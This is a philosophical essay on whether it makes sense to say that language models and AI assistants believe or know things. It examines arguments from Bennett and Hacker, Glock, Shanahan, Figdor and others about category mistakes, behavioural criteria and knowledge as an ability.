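John Searle objects that Bennett and Hacker confuse the grounds for saying that someone is in a mental state with the state itself. We find out that Mary is in pain by watching her, but her pain is a fact about her mind. She might be in pain without showing it, and an actor can groan without being in pain. If behaviour is only how we find out about minds, a thing that cannot behave might still have a mind we cannot detect.

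Bennett and Hacker answer that they never took "Mary is in pain" to mean that Mary is groaning. Glock agrees, but he thinks they invite the objection by calling behaviour "constitutive" of mental states. He suggests that it is part of the meaning of "pain" that some behaviour counts as showing it, though groaning is not part of pain itself. Which behaviour counts can vary with the person, the occasion and what else is on the person's mind. If scientists began to call people intelligent solely because of their brain scans, whether or not they could solve problems, the meaning of "intelligent" would have changed.

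This is a good answer to Searle, but it does not establish the criterial premise. Even if the meaning of "believes" depends on behaviour being able to show belief, it doesn't follow that the word is senseless when applied to something that cannot behave in the right way. The meaning of "speaks French" surely depends on what French speakers do, and no dog can do it. The criterial premise implies that "My dog speaks fluent French" is senseless, but the sentence seems plainly false.

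A defender could loosen the premise and require only that we can describe what it would be for the dog to speak French. But we can give the same kind of description for the pot in the fairy tale, so the loosened premise excludes very little. Bennett and Hacker prefer the strict version. They hold that we cannot meaningfully say that an oyster thinks, because nothing would count as an oyster "behaving thoughtfully". But someone who accepts everything they say about behaviour can still conclude that it is true that oysters do not think.

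Glock remarks that a category mistake would be a serious matter for neuroscientists even if "nonsense" were the wrong word for it. The difference between a false explanation and a senseless one may indeed matter little to a neuroscientist. It matters more to someone who wants to know whether machines lack beliefs, because "machines lack beliefs" can be true only if "machines have beliefs" is meaningful.

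### Verificationism again

The criterial premise also resembles Ayer's discredited test of meaning by observation. Glock replies that the premise requires less than Ayer's test, because we must be able to say what the evidence would be but need not know how to obtain it, even in ideal conditions.

A critic could object that we can state the conditions under which a word applies without mentioning evidence. For example, "cognizes", Glock's general word for perceiving, thinking and inferring, applies to the brain exactly when the brain cognizes. Glock finds this useless as an explanation because it doesn't help anyone tell correct uses of the word from incorrect ones. It is more informative to say that the brain cognizes when it forms beliefs and desires by processing information, but Glock thinks that someone with no idea what would count for or against this has only partly understood it.

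His last reply is that if we could not specify any evidence for a mental word, it would be useless in science even if it had a meaning. That may be right, but a sentence that is useless in science can still be true or false. Wittgenstein's own remark is more cautious than the criterial premise. He says that asking how we can verify a proposition is "only a special form of the question 'How do you mean?'", so a speaker who cannot describe any evidence might still be able to explain what she means in another way.

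Glock admits that people who think brains believe things pass this general test, since they count brain scans as evidence. Nina also passed it when she listed the questions about Lyon that her colleague could ask the assistant. The dispute is about whether the evidence is the kind that gives mental words their meaning.

### Can a brain "sort of" believe?

Daniel Dennett accepts Wittgenstein's remark but rejects the differentialist premise. He thinks that brains and their parts behave enough like human beings for us to apply mental words to them in an adjusted sense. This is a change from 1978, when, according to the philosopher Sober, Dennett called it a category mistake to apply words like "believe" to the parts of a person. *Neuroscience and Philosophy*, a Metapsychology review of the later debate, mentions his complaint that he had helped to develop the criticism now aimed at him.

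Dennett's example is a young child who "sort of" believes her daddy is a doctor, though she doesn't fully understand what a doctor is. He says a robot, or part of a person's brain, can in the same way sort of believe there is an open door a few feet ahead. He considers this a useful research strategy. A scientist can explain a clever ability by less clever ones, and those by even less clever ones, until the last are so simple that a mere mechanism could have them. The explanation then doesn't rely on a little man as clever as Mary.

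Bennett and Hacker answer that the child meets some of the ordinary criteria for belief. She says "Daddy is a doctor" and, when asked where the doctor is, points to her father's office. When the cat disappears under the sofa, her search for it shows where she thinks it is. No part of a brain can speak, point, toddle to the sofa or look puzzled when the cat has gone. They joke that a brain "sort of" believes things only in the sense that it is "sort of" an ocean, because it has brain waves.

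Glock adds a dilemma. If Dennett explains "sort of believes" with other mental words, he needs to explain what those words mean when he applies them to brains. But if he means only that some process in the brain helps cause Mary's belief, the claim makes sense and nobody disputes it, because he is no longer saying that the brain believes anything. The dilemma is less damaging when some of the ordinary behaviour is present, as it is with the child, because Dennett could then say which criteria a thing meets and which it doesn't.

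In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor criticizes Dennett from the opposite position, asking why we should regard other creatures' capacities as weakened versions of ours. A mantis shrimp's vision differs greatly from human vision but isn't inferior for that reason, and she sees no more reason to measure decisions or preferences by the human case.

### Taking scientists at their word

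Biologists write that fruit flies make decisions, and neuroscientists write that single neurons have preferences. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), Figdor argues that they mean these words literally and are referring to the same capacities that people have, a view she calls literalism. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she says that the scientists' sentences might all turn out to be false. She insists only that they can be true or false, which is enough to contradict the Nonsense View.

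Figdor's main evidence comes from mathematical models. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, describes one that psychologists use when a person has to choose quickly between two blurred images. The person decides when the evidence for one option builds up to a threshold. The more alike the images are, the more slowly evidence builds up, so the person takes longer and makes more mistakes. Experimenters fitted the same model to fruit flies choosing between two concentrations of an odour, and the flies' performance worsened as the model predicted. Figdor infers that "decision" stands for the same thing in both cases.

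Drayson replies that a shared model does not show a shared property. Equations for the flow of liquids also predict the flow of cars on a road, but traffic is not a liquid. Other models describe how people recall their options and select a strategy, and researchers have not succeeded in applying those to flies. García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, notes that the experimenters assumed that flies decide, and tested whether a genetic mutation affected the speed and accuracy of the flies' choices.

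In a review of the book, also titled *Pieces of Mind*, Smortchkova suggests that "decision" may already be a technical term when the models are applied to humans, because they leave out so much of what people ordinarily call deciding. If so, scientists who then apply the word to flies are extending the technical sense, not the everyday one.

These criticisms weaken the case for saying that flies decide, but they do not support the Nonsense View. "Traffic is a liquid" is false, not senseless, and Drayson treats "Fruit flies make decisions" as a claim that evidence can count for or against.

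Glock defends the Nonsense View against Figdor. He says neurons cannot act on a belief to get something they want, show surprise when a prediction fails, change their minds because of what they see, or consider someone else's objection. Kepler's laws describe how the planets move, but the planets do not deliberately obey them. Figdor thinks a neuron is literally surprised when what it observed differs from what it expected. Glock objects that "expected" and "observed" are as disputed here as "surprised", so they cannot settle whether "surprised" applies to neurons.

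According to García Rodríguez, Figdor replies to Bennett and Hacker that the rules for mental words have changed and now depend partly on the models scientists use. Glock denies that this has happened for neurons or plants, but allows that it may have happened "to some extent" for non-human animals and computers. Figdor says that only the current evidence limits literalism to living things, and that advances in artificial intelligence may remove this limit. Glock and Figdor are therefore closer to agreement about computers than about neurons.

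### From brains to AI systems

An AI system as a whole is not part of an animal, and Bennett and Hacker acknowledge that attributing psychological properties to computers is "mistaken, but does not involve a mereological fallacy". The objection about parts applies only if someone says that one layer of a network believes something. For the whole system, Glock's argument needs a new fourth step, that the system cannot behave in a human-like way.

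Bennett and Hacker don't argue for that step. They were writing in 2006, before Murray Shanahan applied similar ideas to language models, and they compared computers to filing cabinets and slide rules. A filing cabinet stores information without remembering it, and a slide rule gives the result of a calculation without anything literally calculating. To calculate, they say, one must grasp concepts, know rules and understand operations, and "Computers do not and cannot". This is a claim about which abilities something must have for a mental word to apply to it. It also sounds like an ordinary denial, which could be true only if "This computer calculates" is false, and a sentence must be meaningful to be false.

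The argument is strongest against a base model, which only continues text. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2012) quotes a remark that we say someone speaks to himself only if he can speak in the ordinary sense, and that we do not say it of a parrot or a gramophone. Unlike a gramophone, a base model composes new sentences. But if we give it the opening of a letter by a man who thinks that Lyon is in Switzerland, it will probably continue the letter with the same mistake, and if we give it the opening of an encyclopedia article, it will probably put Lyon in France. It is hard to say which sentence would show what the model itself believes.

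A chat assistant does more of what the child does. It tells a user that Lyon is in France, answers further questions on the same assumption, and may defend its answer or withdraw it when the user objects. It has no father to point at and cannot look under a sofa, but in conversation it states views and responds to objections, which Glock says neurons cannot do.

A defender may deny that the assistant really states or answers anything, because doing so requires beliefs. But on the behavioural premise, we can tell from a thing's behaviour whether mental words apply to it. If we have to know whether the assistant has beliefs before we can describe its behaviour, we can't use its behaviour to find out whether it has them. Glock made the same complaint about Figdor's use of "expected" and "observed".

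The defender may also say that the assistant only imitates people, because its developers trained it on what people wrote. This could be a good reason to doubt that it believes what it says, just as learning that a man is an actor is a good reason to doubt that his groans express pain. But we then conclude that it is false, not senseless, to say the actor is in pain. Bennett and Hacker agree that other evidence can override a criterion. Such evidence makes an attribution doubtful or false.

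Suppose that Nina asks an agent, a language model connected to other software, to get her to Paris by noon. It looks up the timetable, finds that the first train is cancelled and books the next one. Bennett and Hacker say that an animal with knowledge can respond to its environment in ways that an ignorant one cannot, and that "the knower is also the doer". The agent's environment consists mostly of websites and files, but Wittgenstein's remarks don't rule out such an environment.

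Some robots come closer still. A robot vacuum cleaner might see the cat run under the sofa, roll up to the sofa, look underneath with a light, find nothing and try behind the curtain. It would be much more like the child than one that bumps into the sofa and turns round, and it would be doing almost everything that Bennett and Hacker say no part of a brain can do. Dennett's claim about the open door covered robots as well as brains, but Bennett and Hacker's reply works only for brains.

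How human-like a thing's behaviour must be depends on which psychological word we apply to it. The fly's wriggling is enough for it to make sense to say that the fly is in pain, but not that it has beliefs about Lyon. The reverse may be true of a chat assistant, since it can discuss the geography of France at length but cannot flinch or hold its jaw. It could then make sense to say that the assistant believes something, even if it makes no sense to say that it has a toothache.

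Someone who thinks that only living things can believe needs a different argument from this one. Wittgenstein speaks of a living human being, but he also includes whatever behaves like one, and he later mentions ghosts. Glock calls cognition a set of powers that "flesh-and-blood animals" exercise, but he denies that the mind has a fixed essence and accepts that our concepts change. The premises of his argument concern behaviour, not flesh and blood.

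### Could engineers make the sentence meaningful?

Suppose engineers train a base model into an assistant and then put it in charge of the robot that looks for the cat. According to the argument, "It believes that the cat is under the sofa" is senseless when said of the base model but may well be true once the model runs the robot. The difference is due to changes in the machine, since the meaning of "believes" has stayed the same.

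This argument does not fit the Blue Book, where Wittgenstein grouped a thinking machine with a coloured number rather than with a machine that liquefies a gas. If behaviour is what matters, a thinking machine is more like the gas-liquefying machine, because engineers can work towards human-like behaviour as they once worked towards liquefying gases, but no amount of work will give the number 3 a colour.

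Defenders of the argument can accept this, because Glock's premises already make the sense of an attribution depend on what its subject can do. An explorer who meets an unknown animal can say that it is hungry without giving "hungry" a new meaning, and the engineers can likewise say that Friday's robot believes something without giving "believes" a new meaning. Bennett and Hacker allow that we could decide to call a brain conscious if its owner is, and they describe this as "a convention we could adopt", but the robot needs no new convention if it meets the old criteria. Defenders who accept this give up the claim that machines as such cannot believe anything. They can still say that machines that don't behave like us cannot believe anything, but we have to observe a machine to find out whether it behaves like us.

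Monday's model is harder for them to explain. On Friday one of the engineers may say, "On Monday it didn't believe anything about the cat." She seems to be reporting a fact about the machine, and the rest of the team can learn from it how far the work has come. On the Nonsense View her remark is senseless, because Monday's model could not meet the criteria and the negation of a senseless sentence is senseless too. Glock's distinction between having an ability and being able to use it explains why the attribution still makes sense when someone switches off the robot's motors, but it doesn't help here, because on Monday the model didn't yet have the ability.

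It is simpler to say that the sentence was false on Monday and became true on Friday. This keeps the connection between belief and behaviour, and it fits the earlier observation that a translator can translate Nina's sentence without knowing what produced the railway company's reply. A defender who still calls Monday's sentence senseless has to explain why the base model is like the number 3, when it lacked only something that engineers could add by Friday.

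## The charge of category mistake against language models

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London also distinguishes a base model from the larger systems that engineers build around it. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he speaks of a category mistake only in connection with the base model, which he calls the "bare-bones" model. He posted the paper in December 2022, and *Communications of the ACM* published it in 2024. Philosophers on both sides of the recent debate cite it.

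### What a word predictor knows about Burundi

In Shanahan's example, Alice asks Bob which country is south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so she asks BOT, a question-answering program built on a language model, and gets the same answer. She might then say that both Bob and BOT knew that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Shanahan asks whether "know" means the same thing in both cases.

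Bob understands that a person is asking and that his answer will affect what she believes. If she doubts him, he can look it up, ask someone who knows the region or go and see. BOT, by contrast, adds Alice's question to a short script in which a user talks to a clever and knowledgeable AI agent, and the base model continues the script with likely words. In an important sense, Shanahan says, Alice is asking the model only which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human writing. She would be asking the same kind of question if she typed the start of a sentence about who first walked on the Moon, which is a matter of fact, or about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, which is fiction.

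Someone could reply that the model at least knows which words tend to follow others, and Shanahan is willing to allow this. But he argues that it is one thing to know which word probably completes "The country to the south of Rwanda is" and another to know where Burundi is, and that confusing the two is "a profound category mistake". Likewise, he says, knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" can't be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, because that idea "doesn't even make sense".

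The rhyme "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" shows that something can know the next word even when there is no fact to know. But "knows that twinkle twinkle little" is just as bad when we say it of Bob, because "twinkle twinkle little" is not a sentence. Since "Burundi is south of Rwanda" is a sentence, the rhyme does not show that it is senseless to say that the model knows that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

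The example does show that one true description need not entail another. A choirboy who doesn't understand Latin may know that "nobis" comes after "dona" without knowing that he is asking for peace, while his teacher knows both. So someone who can predict the next word may or may not also know what the words say, and the same is true of the model. To conclude that the model does not know where Burundi is, Shanahan needs the further claim that prediction is "all it does, at a fundamental level". Even with that claim, he would have shown only that Alice's remark is false of the model, not senseless.

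Shanahan's use of "category mistake" is closer to Ryle's cricket example than to the example of calling a number green. Ryle's visitor to a cricket match mistakes team spirit for another player's job, and the person Shanahan criticizes mistakes knowledge about words for knowledge about countries. Both hold a mistaken theory, and we can say what is wrong with it.

There is a better argument for senselessness if the bare model is an abstract function, as Beckmann and Butlin define it. But that argument depends on the model being abstract, not on its predicting the next word. A function that computed every movement of a perfectly human-like robot would be just as abstract.

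### Looking into the pot

Shanahan says that the idea of the whole system having beliefs makes sense and that "There is no category error here." He still thinks it is false that BOT has beliefs, because, he argues, nothing counts as a belief about the world we share unless the believer can update its beliefs in the light of evidence from that world.

Most people who believe that Burundi is south of Rwanda have never tested this belief, and have only read it or heard it from someone. Shanahan's requirement allows for that, because it concerns what a thing must be able to do before we ascribe any beliefs to it at all. He then considers systems that can do more than BOT:

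- A system that consults an encyclopedia can check its words against something outside itself, which makes talk of belief more compelling.
- A system that takes images may say "This is a picture of a dog" because it has detected a kennel. Its words are then correlated with dogs in general but not connected with this dog.
- In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model suggests actions such as finding a sponge to clear up a spill, while a separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge which actions are feasible. Shanahan remains cautious even here, partly because the model learned language from text alone and not by living among speakers.

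Assistants that search the web and correct themselves are now common, and they do some of what BOT could not. Shanahan's argument depends on what each system can do, so it cannot support a conclusion about machines in general, and he does not offer one. He says he is not arguing that a system based on a language model could never warrant description in terms of beliefs, and that he advocates no particular account of belief. He can point out that human believers check their beliefs against a shared world, but without an account of belief he cannot show that every believer must.

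Some readers nevertheless took him to mean that a chatbot cannot have beliefs because it is just a next-token predictor. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he rejects this reading and regrets some of his wording. He explains that when he writes that language models do not literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what a model says, even where it would be appropriate if a person said the same thing.

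He says the word's "natural home" is among living, active human beings and other animals. If we ask someone whether the pot over there is full of water, she can walk across, look into it and tell us, which a simple chat program cannot do. As engineers add sight, tools and a robot's body, or an avatar in a simulated world, we need fewer caveats when we speak of the system's beliefs. Speaking of a passive bare model's beliefs goes "too far from the word's original home for comfort".

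Discomfort with a remark comes in degrees, as does meaninglessness in Turing's phrase "too meaningless", but a remark either has a truth-value or lacks one. A remark can also be inappropriate and true. For example, "The clerk was sober this morning" may be unfair to a clerk who never drinks, but it isn't false. Shanahan thinks it natural to tell a colleague that ChatGPT "knows you're a computer scientist", as long as we are speaking loosely. He would presumably ask Nina to add caveats to her remark about Lyon, but nothing in his clarified position implies that the remark is senseless. His position is easier to defend than the charge of a category mistake because it is a much weaker claim.

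### Questions without a right answer

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, turns from belief to consciousness and selfhood. He limits himself to chat systems like those of early 2024, and leaves out image input, reasoning, tools and memory between conversations. He asks us to imagine an entity whose behaviour is as complex as a human society's but which we find completely inscrutable and could never meet in a shared world. Shanahan argues that our concept of consciousness cannot be applied to such an entity, even to suggest that it might be conscious in some way we could not detect. We are tempted to place it among beings that are highly conscious but quite unlike humans, a region that Shanahan calls the "void of inscrutability" and considers empty because the concept does not apply there.

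This is closer to the Nonsense View than anything in his 2022 paper. But he places language models only at the edge of the void, because we can at least hold conversations with them. For systems at that edge, he recommends aiming for poetic rather than literal truth. What we say about them should ring true, as a good metaphor does, and it "cannot be mere nonsense".

Shanahan tries out two images from the psychologist William James on language models. James thought human consciousness is like a saddle from which we look backwards and forwards in time, and not like the spark of a glow-worm, which lights up a single point. A language model produces each token in a separate computation, and an engineer could pause it between two tokens for a year without changing the result. That suggests the spark, but each computation also takes account of the conversation so far and predicts what comes next,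 which suggests the saddle. Shanahan denies that one of these must be the correct hypothesis. He thinks that there may be nothing further to discover, and that questions about the selfhood and subjectivity of such systems have no ultimately right answers, only answers that people may come to agree on.

His approach has changed less than this suggests. In a note to the 2022 paper, he already said that when he asks whether something "really" has a property, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about the thing. But he answered the question about BOT's beliefs with "surely still 'no'", and he gives no such answer about consciousness, which he considers far trickier. His later conclusion shouldn't be applied to belief without further argument. We can show an assistant a map and see whether it corrects its answer about Burundi, but we have no comparable way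 to choose between the saddle and the spark.

Tiuninas (2025), in *The Hard Problems of AI*, does extend the conclusion. He holds that asking whether an AI system is conscious, intelligent or creative is strictly meaningless, and makes sense only as a practical question about how it is best to think of such systems. He complains that earlier writers who dismissed these questions, including Turing, often failed to explain what was wrong with the questions.

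Tiuninas begins his explanation with Wittgenstein's example of a community in which each person has a box that only they can look into and calls its contents a "beetle". The word would work just as well if the boxes held different things, or nothing. Tiuninas argues that we likewise call other people conscious without first establishing that they contain some hidden ingredient, so it makes no sense to look for one in a machine.

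He also argues from vagueness. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra joked that asking whether computers think is about as interesting as asking whether submarines swim. Tiuninas observes that things that swim usually propel themselves and intend to go where they are going, but a submarine only propels itself. We could agree to say that it swims or agree not to, and either way we would have discovered nothing about submarines. He thinks AI systems are similar because they have some features of things we call conscious and lack others. He expects people to start calling them conscious simply because it will be convenient.

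A word can be vague and still make sense. There may be no right answer about whether some men are bald, yet "bald" is plainly true of some men and false of others. We have to examine a particular system to find out whether it is a borderline case of believing, and few people would say that a pocket calculator is one. We also have to know what "swim" means before we can see a submarine as an awkward case of swimming.

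The beetle argument suits sensations better than beliefs. To find out whether a station manager believes that Lyon is in France, we ask her or watch what she does, and we do not imagine that her belief is an experience locked in a box. Tiuninas uses consciousness to represent the other questions, though he admits in a note that creativity is a grey area. He does not dispute that it is correct to call other people conscious. If it is correct even though no hidden ingredient is involved, then "conscious" has an ordinary sense that his argument does not undermine, and someone who calls a machine conscious may be using the word in that sense. At most, he has shown that it is pointless to look for a hidden essence.

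### Not yet, or not at any level of ability

In *Social AI and The Equation of Wittgenstein's Language User With Calvino's Literature Machine*, Mollema (2024) asks whether it is "sensical" to apply mental words to chatbots. He grants that language models can do what people do with words in a typed conversation, where bodies hardly matter, and he counts them as language users in Wittgenstein's sense, though not full-blown ones. But he thinks we give in to a "functionalist temptation" if we also credit them with minds, since a machine can perform a function of a living being without having the being's other properties.

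Mollema compares language models to a machine that the novelist Italo Calvino imagined in a 1967 lecture. Calvino's machine recombines words until a combination affects a human reader. Mollema thinks a chatbot's text similarly gets its meaning from the person who reads it, and that the chatbot takes no part in making sense of anything.

To explain what is missing, Mollema borrows the idea of a "mortal computer" from Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston. A mortal computer maintains itself and works to prevent its own breakdown, and its software cannot be separated from its hardware. Neurons and fungal systems are existing examples. Current chatbots are nothing like this, so he concludes that everyday attributions of psychology to them are "nonsensical". But he answers "not yet" to the question of when to treat AI as human, and he thinks such attributions could make sense someday.

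That answer runs into the difficulty about Monday's model and Friday's robot. If engineers could make "It is angry" true by building a machine that maintains itself, it is simpler to say that the sentence is false of today's chatbots. Mollema's main examples are also emotions such as anger and love, and a living body may matter far more to these than to a belief about Lyon. He compares birds with aeroplanes to show that a machine can perform a function without the living thing's other properties, but the comparison counts against him because aeroplanes do fly. We would need to know whether believing is more like flying or more like having feathers, and we can't learn that from the fact that chatbots do not maintain themselves.

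In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that people who credit language models with intelligence, agency or sentience all commit "a single category mistake", because they project onto the machine what exists only within human practices of communication. The argument relies on the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that a speaker who asserts something takes on a commitment that others can challenge. When a person talks to a model, only people judge whether the output is correct, answer for its consequences and decide what it counts as. Fenoglio holds that no behaviour could show that a system has taken on commitments, because this depends on its position in a practice and not on its abilities. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give a machine such a position.

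The title of grandmaster in chess is a similar case. A program can beat every grandmaster without being one, because the chess federation gives the title only to people, however well a program plays. But "This program is a grandmaster" is false rather than senseless, and we know what the federation would have to do to make it true. If belief were a status like this, Nina's sentence would be false for the same reason.

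Belief is probably not such a status. Someone who keeps an opinion to herself still believes it, even though nobody can challenge her on it. Fenoglio could reply that she still belongs to a community whose members hold each other to what they say. But a cat waiting at a mousehole belongs to no such community, and many people would say it believes there is a mouse inside. Fenoglio's account fits asserting and promising much better than it fits believing.

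### Arguments that try to explain the mind away

Many sceptics make the weaker claim that we have no good evidence of belief in language models. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two ways of arguing for this. They use "inflationism" for the view that at least some attributions of mental states to language models are accurate or appropriate, and "deflationism" for its denial. They start from the idea that if something converses coherently and seems to have a view of the world, we have some reason to credit it with a mind until we learn something that defeats this reason.

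A sceptic may argue that a model's successes are too fragile to show that it can reason. If a student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor will suspect that she has memorized the answers. We may suspect the same of a model that passes a reasoning test but fails when someone changes a few details. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of argument in principle but think that sceptics use it too quickly, because a failure can have other causes. Models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word in pieces such as "str", "aw" and "berry", which is more like a problem of eyesight than of thought. People also make strange mistakes, and we don't conclude that they cannot reason. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they readily answer "two", although Noah built the Ark.

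It is also unclear how closely a believer has to resemble us. People usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If this discomfort is part of what belief is, a system that never feels it has no beliefs, but if it only accompanies belief in humans, a system could have beliefs without it. More tests of the model would not settle which view is right.

Other sceptics argue from how a model was trained or how it computes its output. If next-token prediction explains everything a model does, they say, we need not mention beliefs. Shanahan's phrase "all it does" invites this argument, though he has since disowned it. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that the argument works only if the two explanations compete and the one without beliefs is better. We explain what people do by their neurons and also by their beliefs, and most of us don't think we have to choose. Predicting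 what comes after "2 + 2 =" is itself an arithmetic problem, so a model may learn arithmetic by learning to predict. And because "It predicts the next token" fits any output, it does not help us foresee which problems a model will solve. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) likewise calls it a mistake to treat next-token prediction as proof that models lack understanding, and also a mistake to claim that they think like humans.

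Another version of the argument holds that a model's history rules out mental states altogether. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model produces text without communicative intent, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent people's intentions from their writing, or from later training on their preferences. They also point out that cognitive scientists still disagree about whether a mind needs a body.

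These are good replies to people who think the matter is closed. They do not show that any model has beliefs, and the paper does not say that they do. They also do not directly answer the charge of senselessness. Everyone in this dispute treats a model's behaviour and history as evidence, but only a claim that makes sense can have evidence for or against it. Someone who thinks no claim has been made will say that both sides are confused.

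### Why trust ordinary usage about belief?

The paper's positive view, "modest inflationism", bears more directly on senselessness. Grzankowski and colleagues take people's readiness to apply mental words to language models as evidence about what those words mean. Biologists may teach us that kelp is not a plant, but ordinary use of the word "plant" helped determine which natural group they should look for. Similarly, if people readily say that language models believe things, a theory of belief should try to allow for this unless there is a good reason not to. This evidence can be overridden, as it was when some people wrongly credited ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple early chatbot, with a mind.

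This evidence is only as good as our knowledge of what people say and mean, and the counts of mental verbs in news articles suggest that the practice may be less widespread than the paper assumes. But Grzankowski and colleagues give usage more weight for some mental words than for others. They give it considerable weight for belief, desire and knowledge, which they think we can understand in undemanding terms. On an account like the philosopher Jerry Fodor's, to believe that Lyon is in France is to have an internal state that represents Lyon as being in France and has the usual causes and effects of a belief. A system could have such a state without feeling anything.

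They are more cautious about consciousness, which many theorists think requires a richly integrated mind with emotional sensitivity and self-awareness. A model's statements about its own experience are also poor evidence, because it could be imitating the many descriptions of human experience in its training text.

Ordinary people do not seem to draw the same line between belief and consciousness. One study that Grzankowski and colleagues cite to show how readily people credit language models with minds is about attributions of consciousness. If usage is evidence that language models have beliefs, it should also be evidence that they are conscious, unless we have a theory on which belief is undemanding and consciousness is not. The argument then rests mainly on that theory, which the reader who told Hullman that "belief" implies consciousness would reject.

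Grzankowski and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They do not insist that Fodor's account of human belief is true. They say a system that satisfies it has at least an "F-belief", a simpler state that is still mental, even if human belief involves more. Their reply to the complaint that this makes their view true by definition is that the account picks out a real kind of mental state, not an arbitrary list of conditions. That reply assumes the simpler state deserves to be called mental, which many sceptics would dispute.

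Even so, F-belief would give Nina a definite claim to make. It resembles her second explanation, that something inside the assistant represents Lyon as being in France and makes it answer as it does. Her colleague can understand this claim and look for evidence against it. But it would not show that the assistant believes Lyon is in France just as she does, since her own belief may involve more than an F-belief.

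We also learn little from it about Alice's remark that BOT *knew* where Burundi is. Grzankowski and colleagues count knowledge among the undemanding states but give no account of it comparable to Fodor's account of belief. A lucky guess is not knowledge, so a system could have a true F-belief about Burundi and still not know where it is.

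## Which abilities belief and knowledge require

We need an account of knowledge to say how knowing where Burundi is differs from guessing correctly. Glock defends the capacity approach, on which words like "know" and "understand" describe what someone is able to do.

Glock distinguishes an ability from the conditions for using it and from its vehicle, the physical structure that makes it possible. If a woman can divide an angle with a compass and ruler, something in her brain sustains this ability, but the ability belongs to her, not to her brain. He thinks dualists mistake mental abilities for a separate substance, behaviourists wrongly reduce them to the behaviour that exercises them, and philosophers who identify the mind with the brain wrongly reduce them to their vehicle.

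To find out what an AI assistant can do, we have to vary the questions and the circumstances, as we would with Mary. Two common remarks about AI systems skip this test. People who say "It told me that Lyon is in France, so it knows" are relying on a single piece of behaviour, and a recording could have produced the same words. People who say "It's only multiplying matrices" are describing the mechanism that underlies whatever abilities the system has. A full description of Mary's neurons wouldn't mention French either, but she may still speak it.

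### Knowledge as an ability

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Ryle identified knowing how to do something, such as play chess, with a disposition, a standing tendency to act in certain ways. The acts that exercise it are "observances of rules or canons". He argued in *The Concept of Mind* that knowing how to play chess does not consist in having true sentences about chess in one's head. Kenny and Hacker hold that knowing a fact is also an ability, though it is harder to say what it is an ability to do.

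The British philosopher John Hyman argued in 1999 that to know a fact is to be able to be guided by it, that is, to do, believe, want or feel things for the reason that it is so. If Nina knows that the first train is cancelled, she can stay in bed, warn her office, feel annoyed or work out when she will reach Paris because the train is cancelled, though she need not do any of these things. Hyman's account also explains why we can know only what is true. If the train is running after all, there is no cancellation for her to be guided by, however sure she feels.

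Most philosophers think instead that knowledge is true, well-supported belief, though they disagree about what else it requires. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes the principle that "to know is to believe" as almost universally accepted. The two views may differ on a nervous student who gives the right date for a battle but thinks she is guessing. She once learned the date and can still produce it, so we may want to say that she knows it, but she doesn't seem to believe it.

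If knowledge is a kind of belief, an assistant that has no beliefs can't know anything. Nina's colleague may be willing to say that the assistant knows the timetable but not that it believes anything. These positions are consistent only if knowledge doesn't require belief.

Hofweber and colleagues think one argument that language models have beliefs is too quick. The argument is that many models can name the capital of France, so they know what it is, and since knowing requires believing, they have beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues point out that we can learn about the world from something that knows nothing itself. We can learn from a dictionary, and we can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, but the snow doesn't know anything about the wildlife. Hyman's account explains why, since the snow doesn't do anything for the reason that a deer has passed.

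Hyman's account has its own difficulty, because it must explain what it means for a fact to guide something. A thermostat turns on the heating because the room is cold. If that is enough for the fact to guide it, thermostats know when rooms are cold. Hyman can reply that the cold is a cause of what the thermostat does but not its reason for doing it. We can see the difference in a person, whose response to the cold depends on what else she knows and wants. She may put on a sweater, close a window, or put up with the cold to save money, while the thermostat can only close a switch.

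Systems differ in how many responses they can make, however, and an agent that reads about a cancellation and books another train can make more than a thermostat can. A sceptic may reply that the agent still doesn't act for a reason, because nobody can act for the reason that a train is cancelled without believing that it is. That is plausible about people. But if it is right, knowledge requires belief even on the ability view, and we can't decide whether the agent knows anything until we decide whether it believes anything.

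### Belief and the possibility of error

Ryle thought that belief was also a disposition, but he compared "know" to words for skills and "believe" to words for motives, which describe what a person tends to do. Someone who believes that the ice is thin tends to skate warily, warn others, agree with those who say so, and imagine falling through. No single one of these tendencies is essential, since a person who believes the ice is thin and wants to test a life jacket will head for the middle.

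How a belief affects someone's actions depends on what else she believes and wants, so we can't define the belief by a fixed list of actions. Believing may still require certain abilities, and a common view is that a believer must be able to be wrong.

Hofweber and colleagues develop this answer by comparing belief with imagination. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my belief is defective even if it gives me confidence in the kitchen, whereas imagining the same thing is not defective just because it is false. In their terms, truth is belief's standard of correctness. They argue that a base model therefore has no beliefs, even if it contains representations of the world, because its training adjusts its internal states to predict text. If a simple but inaccurate picture of the world predicted the text best, it would serve that purpose, so its falsity would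 not be a defect.

They don't draw the same conclusion about assistants. When developers train a base model further on people's ratings of its answers, they can reward truthful answers. Truth can then become a standard for the model's representations, making them beliefs. On this account, a model that had no beliefs may gain them through this training, without a robot body.

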